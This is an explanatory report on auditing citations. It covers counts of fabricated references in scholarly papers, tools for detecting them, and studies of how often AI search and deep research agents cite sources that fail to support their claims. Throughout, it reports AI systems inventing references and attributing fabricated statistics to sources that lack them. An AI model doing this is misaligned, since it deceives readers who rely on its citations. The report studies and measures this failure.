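Special characters often caused the garbled data. In one record, the surname Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar", so a program that treated the record as correct would have flagged a possible error by the paper's author, when the error was the library's.

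Denny and colleagues kept the 225 references with author errors and added 239 whose titles they could not find in Semantic Scholar, another database. They searched for all 464 by hand and confirmed that 30 were fabricated, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Thirteen were wholly invented, and 17 paired a real title with at least some false authors. At the field's main conference, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 to 17 in a year.

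They call thirty a minimum, and the true number may be much higher. Of the 73,968 references with no match in the ACM library, they followed up only the 904 that seemed to cite a computing-education venue, so they would have missed an invented article attributed to a psychology journal.

Naddaf and Quill report a similar hand check. Grounded AI, a company that sells citation screening, ran its tool on more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and *Nature*'s news team examined the 100 most suspicious. In 65, the team found at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the references were genuine, and the tool had flagged some of them because of their formatting. The team couldn't settle the other 13, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English. "Unresolved" is the right verdict for those, since an article can exist without appearing in a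 database that covers such journals poorly.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) compared five freely available tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. The problems they counted included wrong authors and bad DOIs as well as fabrication.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
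| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, and one of them contained 26 of the 33 problems, so the ranking could easily change with other papers. But the tool that flagged the fewest references still flagged 28% of the real ones and missed almost half of the bad ones.

CiteAudit is much larger, with 6,475 real and 2,967 fake references. Shi and colleagues made 2,500 of the fakes by altering real entries and found the other 467 in actual manuscripts. On the set containing the manuscript fakes, their detector caught 444 of the 467 (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 real references (5%). GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 47% of the real references.

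They argue that the altered references are realistic because GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in both sets. That comparison covers only one tool and only the fakes. GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of the real references in the first set and 47% in the second. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model, wrongly flagged none of 3,586 real references in the first set and 1,379 of 2,889 in the second. A tool's score on the altered set therefore seems a poor guide to how it will perform on an ordinary reference list.

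When fakes are rare, even a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will mostly flag real references. Suppose 30 of 10,000 references are fake. A detector with the rates of Shi and colleagues' system would catch about 28 of them but also flag some 500 real ones, so about one flag in 19 would be correct. Denny and colleagues' ratio is similar, at 30 in 464, or about one in 15. It makes sense to use such a detector to choose which references a person should check, but not to accuse authors.

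### Why the large counts disagree

Topaz and colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and held in PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

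Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), where researchers post papers before peer review. They estimate 146,932 non-existent references in 2025 alone, assuming the trends in their data up to August held until the end of the year.

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 non-existent references in PubMed Central alone in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in that archive in over three years. The preprint servers therefore do not explain the gap between the two studies.

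Most of the difference probably comes from which references each team looked up. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that the PubMed database gives to each article it lists. This excluded 23% of the references, which they describe as mostly websites, books and reports, but a work that doesn't exist normally has no PubMed identifier either. For the references they did check, they compared the article behind the number with the one named in the reference, filtered out apparent formatting errors, and searched four databases for the titles that remained. This method could find a fabricated reference only if a person or program had attached a real article's number to it.

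A rough calculation suggests that the excluded references could account for the gap. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were fake, so 8,140 fakes imply about 3 million references that month. If 23% of those, or about 690,000, lacked an identifier, the fakes would make up only 1.2% of that group even if it contained all 8,140.

The two teams also count different things. Topaz and colleagues use a system that classifies individual references. Its precision was 91% when three reviewers checked 500 cases without seeing its verdicts, but the team did not measure how many fakes it missed. Zhao and colleagues estimate how many references are fabricated overall, without labelling any particular one fake. They match titles against databases, use a language model to remove non-academic entries and clean up badly parsed titles, and search Google Scholar for titles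 that are still unmatched. Some real works remain unmatched even then, so the team treats the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT as ordinary error and counts only the increase since then as fabrication. This avoids thousands of individual judgments, but anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise the estimate.

The 65 publications in the *Nature* check, out of roughly 4,000, are about one in 60, compared with one in 458 for Topaz and colleagues in the same year. The samples differ, since *Nature*'s covered all subjects and included books and conference papers, but the comparison suggests that the Lancet count is well below the true number. The count is best read as a minimum, though its upward trend is reliable.

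The same team then audited papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in October 2026. According to a press release carried by Business News This Week (2026), they checked the 21.6 million references with a DOI in 500,000 papers. They flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers, and two experts confirmed 85.8% of a random sample of 400, which would leave about 970 real cases. The share of papers affected rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. This count is probably low for the same reason, since the team again checked only references with an identifier.

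Just 27 papers contained more than a third of the fabricated references in the PNAS audit. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers in which at most a tenth of the references were unmatched. Both findings can be true, because a few papers with many fabricated references can account for a large share of the total even if most affected papers contain only one or two.

The number of fabricated references an audit finds also depends on how it defines fabrication. Zhao and colleagues look only for titles that don't exist. Under that rule, the computing-education audit would have found 13 fabricated references instead of 30, because the other 17 had real titles. Russinovich and colleagues also count works with substantially wrong author lists, and *CiteAudit*'s rule can label a real paper fake because of its venue.

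### Whether an AI system wrote it

None of these audits can prove that an AI system wrote a given reference. According to Practical Neurology, the Lancet audit could not determine cause, and it lists paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of papers), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible sources. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, accept that people can make up citations too, but suspect this is rare.

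The case for AI as the main cause of the overall rise is still fairly strong. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the unmatched rate stayed roughly level until late 2022 and then climbed. arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also tended to have higher unmatched rates (a correlation of 0.44). Because this evidence is about papers as a group, an auditor who wants to attribute a single faulty reference to AI needs something like the explanation a co-author of the dental paper gave Naddaf and Quill, that the corrupted citation of Cabanac's preprint came from a language model's suggestion.

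### What publishers do about fabricated references

Screening at the time of these audits let most cases through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of those references remained.

Rules have become stricter in 2026, but they vary considerably. Denny and colleagues write that arXiv has proposed lengthy bans for authors who submit fabricated references, while The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that initial sanctions are already in place. ACM policy allows retraction when AI use has damaged a paper's integrity, and some computing-education venues list fabricated references as grounds for rejecting a submission without review.

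Some conferences have already checked on a large scale whether cited works exist. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, and flagged 9,000 for people to check. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) collected 807 citations from 647 submissions that ICLR's chairs rejected for fabricated references. Badalova and Mayr note that ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers it had already accepted.

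Naddaf and Quill report that the publisher Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject such manuscripts, but can allow revisions if the conclusions still stand and nothing suggests wider misconduct. Wiley may ask the author to clarify minor issues. One Taylor & Francis journal, the *Review of International Political Economy*, bars authors from resubmitting the work.

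Topaz told Retraction Watch that correcting a published paper may be more proportionate than retracting it when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings. But one paper in his team's data had 18 apparently fabricated references out of 30. Resnik and Hosseini would treat fabricated references as possible misconduct when the references serve as data, as they do in a literature review. At the time of the PNAS audit, journals had retracted only two of the 619 affected papers.

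### What a pass means

A database entry is becoming weaker evidence that a work exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that lead to no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Their method accepts a title if several papers have cited it, so a fake title would pass if enough authors copied it. An auditor should therefore open the document when possible, even if the title turns up in a search.

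A pass on the citation link shows only that the named work exists and that a reader can find it. The hospital department's plan passes, although its 30% figure is only a target. Zhao and colleagues think real references that don't support the claim are more common than invented ones and harder to detect.

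## Does the cited passage support the claim, and how often?

After finding the cited document, an auditor has to read it for the passage that should support the claim and decide how that passage relates to the claim. In tests of deep research agents, far more citations fail at this step than at the link, though the size of the difference depends a good deal on how the testers count.

### How a passage can relate to a claim

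Suppose the audit office's evaluation of the invented hospital scheme contains this sentence: "At the 12 participating hospitals, the average wait for a routine appointment fell from 50 days to 35 in the scheme's first year." A claim can relate to that passage in four ways.

| Relation | Meaning | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Support | A reader who accepts the passage would have to accept the claim | "Routine waits at the participating hospitals fell in the first year." |
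| Partial support | The passage supports one part of the claim but not another | "Routine waits and missed appointments both fell." |
| Contradiction | The passage and the claim cannot both be true | "Routine waits at the participating hospitals rose in the first year." |
| Silence | The passage leaves the claim open | "Patients were happier with the service." |

Only the top row passes the strict test, and the other three need different repairs. A writer can fix partial support by cutting the part of the sentence that the passage doesn't cover. A contradiction means that either the report or the source is wrong, and somebody has to find out which. Silence means only that any evidence is somewhere else, possibly on another page of the same document, so an auditor should search the whole document before recording silence.

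Claims that stay close to the passage are hard to judge. "Waits fell by 30%" drops the word "routine". Urgent patients may have waited longer while staff cleared the routine list, and the passage doesn't show whether they did. "The scheme cut routine waits by 30%" adds the claim that the scheme caused the fall. To check this, the auditor needs the part of the evaluation that compares hospitals inside and outside the scheme.

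A change of population or date is just as easy to miss, because nearly all the words still match the passage. "Routine waits at rural hospitals fell by 30%" would need evidence that the 12 hospitals were rural. "Routine waits are down 30% since the scheme began" extends a one-year result to the present, but waits may have risen again since that year.

Simple arithmetic, such as working out that a fall from 50 days to 35 is 30%, doesn't weaken a claim, but a calculation that involves a choice does. For example, if the evaluation gave a separate figure for each hospital, the average would depend on whether the writer counted all hospitals equally or weighted them by number of patients.

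The hardest case is a claim that combines findings from several papers but appears in none of them. Suppose text reminders reduced missed appointments in one study in Norway and another in Chile. A report could cite both studies for the claim "Text reminders have worked in both Norway and Chile," which follows from the two together. It could also cite both for "Text reminders work better in Norway than in Chile," but that doesn't follow, even if the Norwegian study found the larger effect, because the two studies may have measured different patients in different ways.

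### Naming the kind of support

Sarkar and colleagues want systems to show what kind of support a claim has, because even claims that pass a yes-or-no check can relate to their sources in quite different ways. They gave four commercial systems a short quarterly report on a fictional company, Acme, and asked for its revenue in the second quarter of 2025. All four answers would pass such a check, but they used the report differently. One system repeated the figure exactly, one quoted it with some surrounding words, and one rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth paraphrased "total revenue" as "revenue", which assumes that the reader means the same thing by both.

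The differences grow when the question calls for judgment. To answer "Is Acme doing well?", a system has to decide what doing well means and which parts of the report count as evidence. In a simpler example, the source text is "The cat sat on the mat." We can deduce from this text alone that the cat is able to sit. To conclude that an animal sat on the mat, we also have to assume that a cat is an animal.

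Sarkar and colleagues propose giving each statement a label from a fixed list, such as direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, or support that depends on an added assumption. They argue that readers rarely have time to check everything, and that marking a statement only as "supported" may discourage them from looking further. The more specific labels would help readers find the statements that most need checking.

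The case for the proposed labels seems sound, but Sarkar and colleagues have not tested whether people can apply them consistently. They also point out that almost any inference relies on some unstated premise, so the "added assumption" label could end up covering cases meant for the other labels. Induction conflicts with the strict definition of support, because a reader can accept the evidence for a generalization and still reasonably doubt the generalization. An auditor could record the label next to the verdict and state in advance whether inductive support counts as a pass.

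### Citation precision and recall

Many researchers turn individual verdicts into rates with two measures from ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers that Gao, Yen and colleagues published in 2023. Citation recall is the share of statements that are supported by all their cited passages read together. A statement without a citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to a supported statement, either by supporting it alone or because the other citations don't support it without them.

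Neither measure shows whether a better source was available. Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search engines and deep research agents, look for that by comparing two tables. The citation matrix C has a row for each statement and a column for each source the system lists. C<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if statement i cites source j, and 0 otherwise. The support matrix S has the same shape, but S<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if source j actually supports statement i. A judge model fills in the support matrix by comparing every statement with every source, including the sources that the statement doesn't cite. Two measures come from the overlap:

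citation accuracy = Σ C<sub>ij</sub>S<sub>ij</sub> / Σ C<sub>ij</sub>

citation thoroughness = Σ C<sub>ij</sub>S<sub>ij</sub> / Σ S<sub>ij</sub>

Accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement it is cited for. Among all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, thoroughness is the share that the answer cites. A statement is unsupported if none of the sources checked supports it.

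In this example, three statements each cite a different source. Statement 1 cites A, which supports it. Statement 2 cites B, but only A supports it. Statement 3 cites C, but no source supports it.

| | Cites | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | A | A |
| Statement 2 | B | A |
| Statement 3 | C | none |

One of the three citations is accurate, so accuracy is 33%. The answer cites one of the two supporting pairs, so thoroughness is 50%. One of the three statements is unsupported. The matrices show that statement 2 only needs its citation moved to A, while statement 3 needs a new source or must be removed. A plain pass rate would record both as the same failure.

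The two methods give different results when a statement combines sources. An example would be a fourth statement that compares waits at two hospitals, citing D for one and E for the other.

| Measure | Three statements | With the comparison added |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE citation recall | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| ALCE citation precision | 1 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| DeepTRACE citation accuracy | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
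| DeepTRACE citation thoroughness | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| DeepTRACE unsupported statements | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

ALCE checks the comparison against sources D and E together and counts it as supported, whereas DeepTRACE checks it against one source at a time and counts it as unsupported. DeepTRACE therefore penalizes reports for combining sources, which is much of their purpose.

Two of the paper's other measures contain mistakes. "Uncited sources" should be the share of listed sources that the answer never cites, but the printed formula divides cited sources by listed sources. The paper's example correctly gives 0 out of 5.

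"Source necessity" should measure the smallest share of the listed sources that would be enough to support every statement that has support. In the example with three statements, A alone would be enough, so the result is one in three. Venkit and colleagues describe this as finding a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, but that is a different problem. If A and B both support the same statement, one source is enough, but a vertex cover made up only of sources would need both. Their worked example uses the right idea, so the mistake may be only in the description.

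### DeepTRACE's results

Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to each system through its public website and report results as of August 27, 2025. The questions included 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 from experts in fields like medicine and meteorology. The researchers left out the roughly 15% of links whose pages they couldn't read.

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements with no support |
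|---|---|---|---|
| *Search engines* | | | |
| You.com | 68.3% | 24.4% | 30.8% |
| Bing | 65.8% | 20.5% | 23.1% |
| Perplexity | 49.0% | 23.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 39.8% | 23.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |
| *Deep research and extended modes* | | | |
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
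| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| YouChat ARI | 39.3% | 96.8% | 62.9% |

Low thoroughness can be acceptable. If ten sources support a statement and the answer cites one of them, thoroughness for that statement is 10%, though most readers would be satisfied with the one citation.

The extreme results need more caution. Perplexity's deep research answers averaged about 30 statements with 0.2 citations each, or 6 citations per answer. At 58% accuracy, three or four of those are correct. But only about 7 statements per answer counted as relevant to the question, and 97.5% of those had no support, which leaves about one supported relevant statement for every six answers. For both figures to be right, nearly all the accurate citations would have to be attached to irrelevant statements, which is hard to believe because Venkit and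 colleagues describe those statements as mostly introductions and conclusions.

The ranking of the deep research systems is uncertain because some of the reported figures are odd or inconsistent. GPT-5 deep research has the best overall results, but its scores for relevant statements, source necessity and citation thoroughness are all exactly 87.5%, and its share of unsupported statements is 12.5%, although these measures count different things. YouChat ARI supposedly cited all of its roughly 199 sources per answer with only about 66 citations. Gemini's accuracy is 50.3% in the results table and 40.3% in the text. In the search engine results, which don't have these problems, between a third and three-fifths of the citations in the original four products led to a source that didn't support the statement.

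### Fourteen models on the open web

Onweller and colleagues ran a larger comparison in May 2026. They gave 14 models the same web search tools and asked for cited reports on questions from two existing benchmarks. For each sentence and citation pair, a program tested whether the link opened. A judge model then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

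| Model | Produced a cited report | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
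| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

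For all but the three open models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The gap is clearest for GPT-5.4, where only 1 of 2,159 links failed but fewer than half of the claims passed the support check. A reader who clicks a few links and skims the pages would think the claims are much better supported than they are.

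The support rates probably understate how many claims have some backing. The judge gave 0 to claims that the page contradicted or didn't mention and to claims the judge was uncertain about, and Onweller and colleagues do not count these three cases separately. Some other failures come from the parser's backward rule and from scoring each citation separately.

The judge used only the first 5,000 characters of the page, perhaps 800 words, to test relevance, which is usually enough to tell what a page is about. The paper doesn't mention a limit for the support test, but if the same limit applied, claims taken from the middle of a long document would have failed even when they were right.

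The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes, because 130 questions cannot produce a success rate of 83.3% or 16.7%. All the success rates in the table are consistent with 30 questions per model, in which case Pixtral Large's other figures come from only five reports. These problems can't account for a gap of 20 to 50 percentage points between relevance and support, but they make small differences between models meaningless. The results also cover only models available by May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

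### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls (searches and page visits) two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
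| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They report an average drop of about 42 percentage points, with a drop of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of links that worked and pages that were relevant both stayed above 92% throughout. They attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model that has to combine more passages attaches more facts to the wrong source.

Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of claims at each depth, but we can guess it from the percentages. At two tool calls, GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14 claims, and Claude Opus 4.6's 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. Samples that small would give 95% intervals of about 52% to 92% for GPT-5.4 and 38% to 96% for Claude. At 150 calls, GPT-5.4's 16.7%, taken together with the 99.2% of its links that worked, would require at least 120 claims, while Claude's 57.9% could be 11 out of 19.

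GPT-5.4's decline is too large to be chance, even on those counts. Claude's decline might be chance if we compare only its first and last rows, but the almost unbroken fall over seven rows suggests that it is real.

Overload may not explain why claims are less well supported when an agent makes more tool calls. An agent with two calls can write only a short report on what it has just read, while one with 150 can attempt more detailed claims, which are harder to support even if its memory isn't overloaded. A better test would keep the claims the same and vary only the number of documents around them.

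Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, varied how much of each source a model saw rather than how many tool calls it made. A single model, small enough to run on a laptop, wrote 63 cited briefs on machine learning topics. An automatic judge found support for 45% of the cited claims when the model saw the first 400 characters of each retrieved paper, and for 58% when it saw the first 1,500. Most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters.

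Giving the model the right papers did not help by itself. When Chaganti supplied the papers that human authors had cited on the same topic, the share was only 37% with 400 characters of each paper, but it also reached 58% with 1,500. The model apparently needed enough of a paper's text to cite it properly, whether or not the paper was the best one.

These results are compatible with the decline that Onweller and colleagues found, since reading more of each source is different from collecting more sources. Both findings suggest that an agent would do better to open fewer documents and read more of each. But a four-billion-parameter model with a tight input limit may behave differently from a large commercial agent.

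### Medical answers and human-written papers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a program that writes medical questions, collects models' answers with their sources, and checks whether the sources support the statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a later article on AI health misinformation, the results showed that valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models that retrieved documents before answering.

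An answer counts as "fully supported" only if every statement in it is supported. If each statement in a ten-statement answer had a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, only about 35% of such answers would pass. Rates for whole answers are therefore not comparable with rates for single claims, such as those reported by Onweller and colleagues.

People misquote their sources too. Jergas and Baethge estimated in 2015 that 25.4% of quotations in medical journals contained an error (95% interval 19.5% to 32.4%) and that 11.9% contained a major one. Less than a sixth of the problems were indirect references, where a writer cites a paper for a finding that the paper took from another source.

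Baethge and Jergas have since extended the review to 32,000 quotations. More recently, Holden Thorp, a chemist and journal editor, said in an award speech that 17% of citations misrepresent the cited paper's findings. Schneider quotes the speech and refers readers to the extended review.

By these numbers, the best model in Onweller and colleagues' test, which failed on 23% of its claims, did about as well as human authors in medical journals. Most of the other commercial models failed about twice as often. The comparison is rough because the human studies cover published medical papers and people usually did the checking. A judge model that counts every uncertain case as a failure might well give human authors a failure rate above 25%. Running the same judge over human-written and AI-written reports on the same questions would settle this.

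### Which agent made the mistake?

In many deep research systems, one agent searches, another writes notes on the results, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. A number can change or a citation can disappear at any of these handovers, so a failed citation in the finished report doesn't show where the failure began.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors in three open-source systems. They checked each sentence an agent wrote against the input that agent received, and sorted the mistakes into four types.

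| Type of mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The notes give a 30% fall, and the agent writes 40% |
| Reliance on uncited input | The agent copies the 30% from a note that has no citation |
| Uncited output | The note has a citation, but the agent leaves it out |
| Insufficient citations | The agent combines two cited notes and keeps only one citation |

The test first finds every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If those passages together don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination. A judge model then checks whether the cited ones of these passages are enough to fully support the sentence. Finally, it repeats the check with only the passages cited in the sentence itself.

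To find the origin of a faulty sentence in the final report, Hirsch and colleagues run this test on the orchestrator. If the orchestrator made no mistake, they move back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and continue until they find an error or reach an original document. For AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, they found:

| Part of AI-Q | Its own sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors that began there |
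|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one document | 3.8% | not listed |
| Searcher, summaries of several documents | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, yet most errors in the final report began with the orchestrator. One reason is that the orchestrator leaves out many of the researcher's notes, so the mistakes in those notes never reach the report. The tracing method probably exaggerates the orchestrator's share, though, because it works backward and stops at the first mistake it finds. When both agents mishandled a claim, it attributes the error to the orchestrator.

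About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and nearly all the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The final report from MS-Agent, another system, sometimes cited the internal numbers of an agent's notes instead of the documents the notes were based on. Many of these two systems' failures to link a claim to a supporting passage are therefore bookkeeping errors, and the supporting document may still be in the system's records. The third system, TrajectoryKit, runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of its final errors were hallucinations. It often invented a precise statistic and attributed it to a source that didn't contain it.

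Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. These rates look worse than Onweller and colleagues' partly because uncited claims count as failures here. The rates come from only 20 questions, and on a larger set of 50, AI-Q's recall was 64.5%.

Based on this diagnosis, Hirsch and colleagues separately tested two simple fixes on those 50 questions. The first replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the original pages, and the second told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised recall to about 70% without reducing the quality of the reports. The standard errors are around four percentage points, so a gain of five points is encouraging but not conclusive.

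### A supporting passage may not be the one the system used

None of these measures shows whether the system got a claim from the document it cites. GopherCite, for instance, chooses its quotation only after answering.

Suppose an agent reads the software vendor's brochure and writes that routine waits fell by 30%. A separate citation step then finds the audit office's evaluation and cites it for the claim. The cited passage supports the claim, so the reader has good reason to believe it. But the agent may have taken five other statements from the brochure that the evaluation doesn't cover, and the reader couldn't tell this from the finished report.

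Adding citations afterward also changes the search, because the system now looks for a passage that matches a sentence it has already written. One matching passage is enough, so the search can succeed even when most of the available evidence contradicts the sentence.

*A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, a benchmark for answering patients' questions from hospital notes, compares three approaches: writing the answer and citations together, writing the answer and then adding citations, and writing the answer only from sentences selected beforehand. The third ties the answer most closely to its evidence, though a model can still use what it learned in training. In a 2025 study cited by Onweller and colleagues, Saxena and colleagues compared citing during writing with citing afterward and found a trade-off between how many claims get a citation and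 how many citations are right.

Repairing citations after the draft has a similar drawback. Chaganti tried dropping unsupported claims, rewriting weak ones and reattaching their citations to other sources. Each repair raised the share of claims with support, but the briefs then cited fewer of the papers they should have cited. None of the repairs beat the original draft on a score that multiplies support by coverage of those papers.

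A reader deciding whether to believe a claim needs to know whether the cited passage supports it, while a developer trying to fix the system needs to know which passage the agent used. The logs that Hirsch and colleagues worked from record what each agent received, which narrows down the possible passages, but an agent may ignore a passage it receives. A more direct test would be to remove the passage, run the agent again and see whether the claim changes. Because agents don't write the same report twice, the test would need many runs with the passage and many without it.

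## How far can a judge model be trusted to check support?

Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 verdicts on whether a source supported a statement. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found that reviewing one difficult case by hand took about four minutes. At that pace, 80,000 verdicts would take more than 5,000 hours, so Venkit and colleagues used a judge model, GPT-5.

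A judge model receives a claim, the text of the cited page and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict. An auditor can also ask it to quote the words it based the verdict on. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, used a very simple version, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o received one sentence and one passage at a time and could answer only "full support", "partial support" or "no support".

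### Where errors enter

Some errors happen before the judge reads anything, when a program extracts the text from the web page. Venkit and colleagues looked through roughly 100 extractions and found stray menus and advertisements, which they considered minor. A missing table would be worse. If the audit office's evaluation of the invented hospital scheme gives waiting times in a table and the extractor drops the table, the judge will find no support for a claim that the evaluation supports.

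Long documents cause a different problem, because some judges can take in only a few hundred words at once. The software cuts the document into chunks and passes the claim if any one chunk supports it, so a claim that combines facts from page 3 and page 40 fails even if the whole document supports it. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, ran the same judge on whole documents and on chunks of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Where a claim's wording was spread over several chunks, chunking switched more than 10% of verdicts from supported to unsupported in 8 of 11 datasets, and fewer than 5% the other way in all 11.

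Someone also has to choose which passage the judge reads. In Thakur and colleagues' study, a sentence could have up to 20 citations, but the budget allowed for checking only the first. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for reports on computer science literature. In this benchmark, the systems being tested supply the excerpts from their own sources, and an excerpt can easily leave out the sentence that limits a finding.

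The instructions then have to cover doubtful cases. Onweller and colleagues' judge fails any claim it is uncertain about, while Thakur and colleagues told theirs to use its best judgment. ScholarQA-CS2 can give half credit when only the source's title is available. Judges can also apply the same instructions differently. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) gave three judges the same prompt and the same 11,943 claims, each of which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had attributed to a YouTube video. The judges marked between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims as unsupported.

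A judge can also rely on its own knowledge instead of the passage. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a model passed a claim because it took "Red Devils" and "United" to be the same football club. That is correct, but a reader who doesn't follow football couldn't learn it from the document. The inference is harmless in this case, but relying on outside knowledge would do damage if a judge passed a claim it recognized as true when the cited page was about something else.

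Judges rely heavily on matching words. In summaries and long answers, Godbole and Jia's judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the document. A research claim that repeats the document's wording but changes the population or date is an error of this kind.

### Measured agreement with people

Venkit and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 100 pairs and found a correlation of 0.62. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval is about 0.48 to 0.73. If the labels were evenly split between yes and no, and mistakes were equally common in both directions, a correlation of 0.62 would mean that the judge and the people agreed on 81% of pairs. At that rate, they would disagree on about 15,000 of the 80,000 pairs.

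That is close to an older result. Onweller and colleagues report that on AttributionBench, a 2024 benchmark for this task, even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the purpose reached only 80% macro-F1. (F1 combines how many cases of a label the model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label, and macro-F1 averages this over the labels.)

Thakur and colleagues had far more human verdicts, covering 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage. The pairs came from 45 submissions to the retrieval-augmented generation track of the 2024 round of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Systems in that track answer questions with cited passages. Trained assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judged the pairs without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, and agreed with it on 56% of them. Given how often the assessors and GPT-4o used each label, they would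 have agreed on about 34% by chance.

GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors: it labeled 18% of the pairs "no support", compared with their 35%. For another 4,165 pairs, on different topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise probably came from the assessors deferring to the model.
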